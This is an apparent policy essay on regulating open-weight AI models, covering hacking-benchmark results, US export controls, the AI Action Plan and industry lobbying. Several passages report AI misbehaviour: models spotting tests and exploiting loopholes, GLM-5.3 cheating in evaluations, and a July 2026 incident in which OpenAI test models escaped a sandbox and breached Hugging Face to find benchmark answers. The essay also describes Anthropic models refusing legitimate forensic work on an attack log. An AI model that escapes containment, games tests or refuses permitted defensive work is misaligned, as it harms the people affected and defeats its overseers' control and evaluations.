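Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Anthropic's Mythos 5 also depends on which test is used. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives results on three tests. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. It was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench and completing 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247 in a six-hour test.

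A lag measured in months also leaves out the price of running the models. In AISI's tests, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts with a cheap, weaker model may do better than the lag suggests.

### What a test score leaves out

The conditions of a capability test may make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. AISI's ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that gets through one might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

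Bengio and colleagues also report that models more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not reveal a dangerous ability. Exploiting loopholes can instead inflate the score. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A right answer reached by cheating does not show that a model has the skill being tested, although a talent for getting round rules may itself be worrying in a hacking tool.

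Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Even when a test finds a dangerous ability, it may not show that anyone will be hurt.

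Even strong evidence of a model's ability can leave its likely harm unclear. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. But Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding the flaw is only one of several steps, and that an attacker must still set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

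Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued earlier that autumn that GLM-5.3 was a test of the critics' predictions. He wrote that by every measure it had reached the level of ability that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, yet more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence that much had changed. By 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, he still largely held that view but said he was nervous about it.

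The security specialist Adrian Sanabria offers another explanation for the lack of attacks. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), he wrote in September that he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about. His best guess was that criminals were still making enough money from flaws that were years old and had no reason to look for new ones. If he is right, the lack of attacks reflects criminals' current income more than the model's abilities, and it could change once defenders fix the old flaws.

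### The same work for attackers and defenders

Defenders and attackers both have to find a software flaw before they can fix or exploit it. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. eWeek reports that Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside GLM-5.3. These figures are evidence both of useful defensive work and of how many ways into those systems a hostile user could find with a similar model.

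A government that monitored the number of newly discovered flaws would struggle to interpret a rise, which could mean that defenders were getting ahead of attackers or that attackers would soon have more flaws to exploit. Lambert saw the rapid growth in disclosures in October 2026, and reports that security teams were under strain, as signs that the system was working. A critic could cite the same strain as early evidence of harm.

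The ambiguity is greatest with security fixes. Mozilla publishes its fixes to help protect Firefox users, and those fixes gave GLM-5.3 the information it needed to build the attacks. A defender might run the same analysis to check that a fix was complete.

Refusals are also ambiguous evidence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. That is a real difference from closed models, but a model that refused all such tasks would also block researchers with legitimate reasons to ask. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, mostly on reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works), which defenders do every day to understand malicious software.

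What matters is whether attackers or defenders gain more, and Bengio and colleagues describe evidence on both sides. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, while one study suggests that attackers have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI would favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. Defenders must block every way in because an attacker needs only one. But an average advantage for attackers doesn't show that a particular open release did more harm than good, which is what NTIA's plan asks officials to establish.

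### Could a test result be the trigger?

Defenders of monitoring can reasonably reply that officials don't have to wait for observed harm and could instead base a rule on the leading indicators that NTIA wanted them to watch in closed models. Once a closed model passed a particular test, developers would have to withhold the weights of any later model that passed it.

Recent experience gives this reply some support. In July 2026 AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Three months later, GLM-5.3 was two points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index and five below Mythos Preview. A government that assumed in April that an open equivalent would arrive within about six months would have been roughly right. But this is only one case, and GLM-5.3's weaker results at building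 attacks suggest that a combined index can hide important differences.

Using capability as the trigger would require changing NTIA's plan, which lets officials consider a restriction only when marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. Passing a capability test doesn't by itself meet that condition. Officials would have to fix the capability level in advance and hold later models to it, even when rivals had already published something similar. They would then have to defend restrictions that each prevent little on their own. The exact level is for lawmakers to decide, but the decision to stop moving the baseline has to come first.

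They would also need to test a model without its safeguards, as its future users could run it, because testing the version that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about the risk. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set lower triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones, because access controls and monitoring can't reduce the risk once the weights are released.

The evidence can also arrive too late. Axios reported on GLM-5.3 on 14 August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about five weeks later, and Epoch's estimate followed on 16 October. Testing at that speed could inform a decision about the next model but not about GLM-5.3, which was already out. For a rule to work, the test would have to come before publication. That is possible in principle, since Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments,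 according to Axios. Early access to closed models would help too. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release a public one, so a government that can test those models gets a longer warning than the published lags suggest.

Forecasts based on closed models fail when an open model reaches an ability first. Zhang gives two examples from around the start of 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, and Kimi K2.5 had the best results at searching and browsing the web when it came out. These examples show that closed models do not always lead, though neither ability is a weapon. A developer could also train an open model specifically for a dangerous task that the leading companies avoid, and there would be no warning from closed models.

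Monitor-and-respond also fails where tests can't give a clear answer, as with Anthropic's uncertainty about whether its model could help people build weapons of mass destruction. Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before publishing it could hold back nearly every advanced model, since current tests can't show that. Blocking publication only once somebody has shown that a model is dangerous would let the doubtful ones through. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Better tests would leave fewer doubtful cases, but someone would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof in the rest.

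## What happens when political priorities change before the evidence arrives?

NTIA published its plan in July 2024, less than six months before a new president took office. If the evidence that would justify a restriction had been equally likely to arrive at any time over the next four years, the chance of it arriving while the officials who had promised to respond were still in office would have been about 12%.

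NTIA's timing was unlucky but not unusual. American presidential terms last four years, so if an agency makes a promise at a random point in a term and the evidence takes three years to arrive, there is a three-in-four chance that an inauguration will come first. Some inaugurations change little, because voters re-elect the president or choose a successor who agrees with him, but the one in January 2025 changed a great deal.

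### The executive order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it without asking Congress. President Biden's order of October 2023 commissioned NTIA's report and required companies to tell the government about their safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, so the total roughly measures the computing used to train a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

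NTIA's findings had never been binding, so the revocation did not change their status, but it did remove the instruction under which agencies had been working on the subject. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objected that Biden's order foreshadowed an "onerous regulatory regime" (the text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). That is an objection to regulation in general, and no test result from a monitoring programme would have answered it.

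### What the diffusion rule controlled

On 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This "diffusion rule" mostly concerned advanced chips. It let 18 allies buy them almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the existing barriers against China and other states under an arms embargo.

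The rule also put the first US export controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) justifies the controls on the grounds that malicious actors might use advanced models to develop chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems or carry out mass surveillance.

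A company would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and officials would presume refusal for most destinations. Companies based in the US or an allied country could send weights to most of the world without a licence if they stored them securely. The security standards, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required companies to keep weights on dedicated devices in windowless server rooms, with either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Companies also had to limit how fast information could leave any interface connected to the weights.

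The same standards ended with a clause exempting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company storing a model in Brazil would have had to keep it in a windowless room, but it could have posted the same file online for anyone to download.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes three exclusions from the control on weights. The control did not cover published weights. It also did not cover closed models built from published weights with limited further training, up to 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The third exclusion was for closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model, as measured by training operations.

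The last exclusion made the threshold move. If *P* is the number of operations used to train the most powerful published model, the control began at roughly

max(10²⁶, *P*)

Suppose *P* was 5 × 10²⁵. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need a licence. If another developer then published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, the closed model would no longer need one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards". The reasoning resembles NTIA's idea of marginal risk, since an adversary gains little from stealing a model weaker than one it can download. But it also meant that one developer could loosen the control on everybody else's closed models by publishing its own model.

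When the Bureau issued the rule, it did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. It had therefore prepared the control on weights before any model was subject to it.

The exclusion of published weights was provisional. The Bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish currently outweighed the risks, and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes the exclusion to the government's "present assessment". Officials who changed that assessment could have built on parts of the rule, which already named the agency in charge, relied on an existing law (the Export Control Reform Act of 2018) and had a measurable threshold and a licensing procedure. NTIA had left all of these unsettled.

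Even then, restricting open weights would have required the Bureau to narrow the exclusion and defend the change against the argument that publishing weights is protected speech. Enforcement abroad was also doubtful. The rule claimed jurisdiction over closed models trained anywhere with chips subject to US controls, and Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) argued that the Bureau was making more claims of this kind than it could enforce.

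### How the rule ended

Well-informed observers expected much of the rule to survive. On 30 January 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to prepare for it. Its lawyers pointed out that many agencies had worked on the rule and that the rivalry with China that motivated it had not changed under the new president.

Chip and AI executives had already argued that the rule would slow development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips. In April, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it. They wrote that it would push other countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

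The Bureau announced the withdrawal on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with the licence requirements. Its head told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and the Bureau promised to replace it. No company ever had to apply for a licence to export model weights under the withdrawn rule.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said in the government's official journal that the controls were necessary to protect national security. Four months later, under new leadership, the bureau said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the controls would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The announcement contained no new finding about how dangerous advanced models were and did not discuss model weights.

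The control on weights disappeared because it was part of a larger rule whose opponents mainly objected to limits on chips, and this may be the most useful detail for judging the critics' argument. Nobody had to show that exporting the weights was safe. A separate rule on weights would have had fewer opponents, but perhaps also fewer officials willing to defend it.

Gibson Dunn was right that the aim of keeping American AI technology from adversaries would survive. The new leadership shared it and issued guidance that exporters might need a licence for chips if they knew the chips could help train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in embargoed countries. But keeping the aim did not give the government a legal power, and companies that had ignored the January rule ended up better off than those that had spent money preparing for it. Companies therefore have less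 reason to prepare the next time a government announces a control.

### The AI Action Plan

The Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025, almost a year after NTIA's report. It praised open-weight models because start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses could run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academics needed them for rigorous experiments. It also argued that they had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards, so America needed leading open models of its own.

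Under the plan, the decision to release a model openly was fundamentally up to the developer, and the government's job was to create a supportive environment. Its section on open weights set no threshold at which that would change. It also gave NTIA, which had recommended being ready to restrict open-weight models, the task of helping to persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes this support as unexpected, since some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared. The administration did not settle on a single view afterwards. SiliconANGLE reports that it considered trade restrictions and sanctions against Chinese developers of open models in 2025 and 2026.

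The plan kept much of the monitoring. It told CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to test the most advanced models for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It used a version of NTIA's leading indicators, arguing that the risks in the best American models were a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have. It also kept one type of response that NTIA had considered, controls on materials, by requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers.

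It dropped the idea that test results might lead the government to restrict publication. A defender of the plan could fairly say that this made no practical difference in 2025, because Biden's officials had also exempted published weights. The events of 2025 show how quickly a government can lose the means of responding to a trigger, but they are not an example of a government ignoring one, because neither administration had announced that an open-weight model had crossed a danger threshold.

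### The same evidence, a different danger

The flood-plain problem arises even if the government's aims stay the same. A change of government adds a simpler difficulty, because the people who read the evidence are not the people who asked for it. The two groups may agree on every measurement and still disagree about which results would be bad news.

Officials have worried about at least three different things in connection with open-weight models.

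| Main concern | Evidence that matters | A very capable American open model is |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | How much the model helps people make weapons or break into computers | A possible reason to restrict |
| Chinese influence | Censorship, hidden weaknesses and the spread of Chinese models | An alternative to promote |
| Market concentration | How few companies control the leading models | A competitor to welcome |

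NTIA's plan for restrictions was mostly about misuse, but NTIA also saw a benefit in open models taking market control away from a few large developers. An official who cared mainly about that benefit could welcome a strong test result.

The Action Plan gave much more weight to Chinese influence. It directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and to look for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or exploit a system. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, links the study of talking points to the growing popularity of Chinese models. Both are reasonable things to test, but whether a model will discuss Tiananmen Square may have no bearing on how useful it is to someone making a weapon.

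The change in priorities also affects what evidence exists. An administration directs its testing staff, proposes their budget and decides whose advice counts. Under the diffusion rule, for example, a company unsure whether its model needed a licence could have relied on a technical opinion from the AI Safety Institute. Those opinions were no longer needed once the government dropped the rule. If a new team replaces the old tests, nobody will be measuring the old indicator, so nobody can say whether it has passed its threshold.

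A new government can drop its predecessor's commitments in good faith. Voters may have wanted a government that put more weight on innovation, and a government bound by every earlier promise could not correct a mistaken one. This is still a problem for monitor-and-respond policies, because in 2025 the decision to restrict models depended at least as much on an election as on the evidence about models that supporters say it depends on.

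### Can priorities swing back?

Priorities can also move towards action. The Biden administration went from recommending no restrictions on open weights to controlling the most advanced closed weights in less than six months, without any change of president. The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's AI order, also moved towards oversight in August 2026, when it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. But the framework excluded open-weight models (Park, 2026, *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*).

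A political shift back towards restriction also has less effect than a shift away from it, because a new government can cancel an order or a rule within days but cannot recall models that developers published under the previous one. Suppose governments that favour restriction alternate with governments that don't, each for four years. A developer whose model is held back can publish it when the next government takes office, so the restriction lasts four years at most.

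A statute would last longer, because repealing it takes the same steps as passing it. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety had done well, and the industry's groups had done badly.

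The results are weaker evidence of a coming restriction on open weights. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Congress could pass strong laws on all three without mentioning model weights. Transformer found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that any permanent, mandatory system of risk assessment should specifically include open-weight models, which suggests that their inclusion is not assured.

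Any such statute would also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Congress would not need his approval to subpoena companies and testing agencies for what they know about dangerous capabilities, which would help keep the evidence public even if the administration lost interest. Congress could also fund CAISI's testing through the annual spending bills. Trump would have to sign those too, but he has a strong reason to, because agencies shut down without them.

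Trump's term runs until January 2029, two years after the new Congress takes over. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, as AISI estimated in July 2026, a dangerous new hacking ability that appeared in a closed model in early 2027 would reach open models well before a different president could sign a law about it.

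## Who depends on open weights, and how does that raise the cost of restricting them later?

Wide adoption makes a later restriction harder in two ways. Companies that gain from open weights can organise to defend them, which makes leaders less willing to act. A restriction also does more damage when more people rely on the models it restricts, even if none of them lobbies. An official deciding whether to restrict should weigh the damage but not the lobbying, which affects only whether the restriction can get through. In the earlier invented examples, the damage is the cost *C*, and lobbying lowers the chance that leaders are willing to act.

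### How a policy acquires defenders

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups lobby and others with more at stake do not. Everyone in a group gains when its lobbying succeeds, including members who paid nothing, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others. Suppose a policy is worth *V* to the whole group, member *i* receives a fraction *F*ᵢ of that, and a campaign costs *K*. The member will pay for the campaign alone if

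*F*ᵢ × *V* > *K*

Suppose a restriction would cost one cloud company $50 million and ten million hobbyists $20 each, and a campaign against it costs $1 million. The hobbyists would lose $200 million in total, four times as much as the company, but only the company has a reason to pay for the campaign. The amount of lobbying is therefore a poor guide to who would lose most. The people a restriction would protect are even harder to organise, because each would gain only a slightly lower risk of a cyberattack or an epidemic and would never know whether the restriction had spared them.

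The political scientist Paul Pierson added that policies help create the groups that defend them, an effect called policy feedback. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) he asked why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut welfare spending less than they had hoped. Much of his answer was that existing programmes had produced organised beneficiaries who would notice a cut at once, while the savings were spread thinly over all taxpayers.

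The same process can happen under a monitor-and-respond policy, because companies keep building on open models while officials watch. The American government went further in 2025, when it told agencies in its AI Action Plan to encourage adoption of open models. The comparison with welfare is imperfect, though, because a company that loses access to new open models can usually pay for a closed one, while a pensioner can't get a state pension from anyone else.

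### California's SB 1047

By 2024 the defenders of open weights were already well organised. California's Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. Developers can't shut down other people's copies of published weights, so open-model supporters saw the bill as a ban in practice. Wiener amended the shutdown requirement to cover only copies that the developer controlled.

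The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator kept fighting the bill, and Meta, Google and OpenAI also objected. Some opponents argued that the threat of lawsuits would still discourage developers from publishing weights. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

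Critics of monitoring can point out that this coalition was in place within two months of NTIA's report. They can less easily show that it caused the veto, because people with no stake in the bill also found Newsom's stated reason persuasive. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the leading developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The letter of July 2026

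The coalition was much larger two years later. On 24 July 2026, as the Trump administration threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories fall roughly into five categories, though several could belong to more than one.

| Main interest | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
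| Develop open models | 8 | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia, Reflection |
| Use AI in their own products or operations | 8 | Arena, Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow |
| Sell hosting, hardware or networks | 3 | Dell, Hugging Face, Telnyx |
| Invest in start-ups | 3 | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
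| Non-profits and associations | 3 | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

Ten days later, the list on Microsoft's website had 273 names. The additions included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, companies that rent out computing power or host open models (such as CoreWeave and Together AI), and large customers such as Uber and Spotify. At least eight signatories are investment firms, and about a dozen are foundations, non-profits or volunteer communities. No university is on the list, although the signatories name universities among those who benefit.

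The signatories asked Washington to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to fund shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models, but argued that these laws should not restrict the ordinary practice of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

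They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights once they are published, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' models, and they favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

That standard would make an early response difficult, because harm is hard to demonstrate without usage logs and any demonstration comes after people have copies of the weights. The signatories did not explain when a restriction would stop being premature.

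Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the letter on the first day, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that these closed-model leaders had the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put OpenAI on the other side. Signing was easy for the two companies, because the letter commits nobody to anything and both publish some open models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, the Chinese developers with the most to lose from American sanctions, have not signed either.

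Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter. But he disputed its claims about safety, arguing that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, attackers might be able to move quickly while defenders needed years. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

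Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies to press for open research and regulatory support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's position on open weights tends to follow from how it makes money. Nvidia sells more chips whenever another model gains users, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it can run. This fits Olson's account, since a chipmaker with billions at stake would pay for a campaign even if no other company joined.

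### Hobbyists and independent developers

Individuals are a large part of the open-model world. Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) reports 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Models from independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads that year, up from 17% before 2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) puts the figure at 38.7%. Many of these developers take a company's model, compress it to run on an ordinary computer or adapt it to a new purpose, and share the result.

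These numbers measure activity and are weak evidence of political influence. The user total includes both hobbyists and professionals, and about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. NTIA's 2024 public consultation drew 332 comments in total, including those from companies.

Hobbyists are represented in the July letter mostly by other signatories, including Ollama and LM Studio, which make programs for running models on a personal computer, and volunteer communities such as EleutherAI and GPU MODE. Olson's theory would predict this, since a company that sells tools to hobbyists has a reason to speak for them that no single hobbyist has. There is little evidence that hobbyists have changed a government's decision by themselves. Their practical influence is probably greater, because a model is much harder to withdraw when thousands of people can adapt and repost it.

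### How much people use open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Their cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models for 723 million. Chinese developers had overtaken American ones only in summer 2025.

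Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the count. The count can also understate use, because a large company may download a model once and serve millions of customers from that copy. Lambert and Brand found the same trends in other measures of use. Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, later signed the July letter.

Surveys of business spending give a better idea of what a restriction would cost. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. According to a Chinese newspaper's account of the findings, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), open models' share of the tokens these companies used (the fragments of text by which providers measure use) rose from 11% to 19% in a year. Their share of spending on models fell from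 6% to 4% because they had become so cheap, averaging $0.13 per million tokens against about $0.70 for closed models.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of dependence. If open models supply a share *s* of tokens at a fraction *r* of the closed price, replacing all of them with closed models at the average price raises the total bill by

1 / (1 − *s*(1 − *r*)) − 1

With *s* = 0.19 and *r* = 0.13/0.70, or about 0.19, the increase is 18%. The shares for the previous year imply an *r* of about 0.52 and an increase of only 6%. The percentage increase from losing open models therefore roughly tripled in a year, while the total bill also grew fast. In the earlier invented example, the cost of restricting grew by 25% per release cycle.

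The 18% estimate is for a complete loss of open models. It is too high in one respect, because companies would move much of their routine work to cheaper closed models or do without it. But it leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines to keep data private, and those that have built products on them.

Chinese models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open models, led by Moonshot AI's Kimi with 61%. Meta's Llama, the leading American family, had 7%. A rule aimed only at Chinese models would affect most of this spending, but less than 4% of what American companies spend on models overall.

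Other measures of the market's size vary widely. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 55% of tokens in the first full week of November on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between models. OpenRouter's users are the most likely to shop around on price. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers include many smaller businesses. Among Ramp customers that buy AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

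The AI start-up Lindy and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase depend on open models mainly for the price. Lindy, which has 25 employees, was paying more for AI than for its staff. In June it changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 and, by its own account, cut the cost of running models by about 95% with no loss of reliability. Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending. A company that can switch in one month can probably switch back, although Lindy might not be able to afford it.

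Companies depend more heavily on an open model when they train their own products from it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). After a restriction, Cursor could keep using Composer 2, but it would need a different starting point for the next version.

Scientists have come to rely on open models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds open-weight families in 87% of this year's papers that use several families of language model, and Qwen in 62%. Such papers often compare many models, so including a model does not mean the research depends on it. But a scientist who wants to change a model's internals, or repeat an experiment years later, needs a copy that no company can alter.

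Governments also have a stake in open weights. South Korea has chosen five domestic organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive national models, and Switzerland and the EU fund similar work. Poorer countries have fewer alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud facilities with the specialised chips that AI needs. In other countries, an agency can run a small open model on its own servers or send its data to a foreign provider.

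Much of this use would survive a narrow restriction. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. These models are far from the frontier, so a rule limited to the models most capable of hacking would affect almost none of them. But the Kimi models that dominate business spending are among the largest and most capable open models, so even a narrow rule would affect the firms with the most money at stake.

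### The Hugging Face breach

A vivid case of dependence on open weights arose during an emergency in 2026. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could attack software. It had switched off their safeguards to measure this accurately and confined them to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. They then took over an unsecured service belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and attacked Hugging Face from there. They wanted to pass a test called ExploitGym and were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

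The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it began with a malicious dataset that made the company's computers run the attackers' code. The models collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

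Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed. Its staff first sent the log to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face's staff turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own hardware. They reconstructed the attack in hours, a job they thought would usually take days. No stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

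Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, gives the episode as one reason not to ban foreign open models outright, since they do work that America's leading laboratories do not support. The episode is good evidence that a ban would cause a real loss, because Hugging Face needed the model and had tried the alternative first. GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse the work, but its lack of refusals also worries its critics. As reported earlier, SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given.

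The case for open weights is weaker than Hugging Face's experience suggests. Closed providers could give vetted security teams a version that doesn't refuse, although those teams would still have to send their data to the provider. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an incident. Even if new releases had been restricted, Hugging Face would have kept its copy of GLM-5.2.

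Critics can't cite the breach as open-weight misuse either, because the attackers were closed models that had escaped from their developer's test. But Uren expects open models to be capable of similar hacking soon, and anyone could then switch off their safeguards.

### What a late restriction still buys

The stock of models that people have already downloaded reduces what a late restriction can achieve, by an amount that depends on the danger.

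A late restriction on open models can't prevent attacks that released models already make possible, but it may still prevent harder ones. Suppose an attack requires a model that scores 100 on some scale, the best open model scores 70, and open models improve by 5 points a month. If a restriction takes effect in month 3 and every developer obeys it, open models stay at 85 and can't be used for the attack. If it takes effect in month 8 instead, people already have copies of models that score 110, so it can't prevent that attack. It can still prevent one that requires a score of 150, which open models would otherwise reach in month 16.

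The models already released also make it less disruptive to restrict new ones, which critics tend to overlook. If the government stopped new releases tomorrow, users would lose almost nothing on the first day, because Lindy could go on running DeepSeek-V4 and researchers could keep the models they have.

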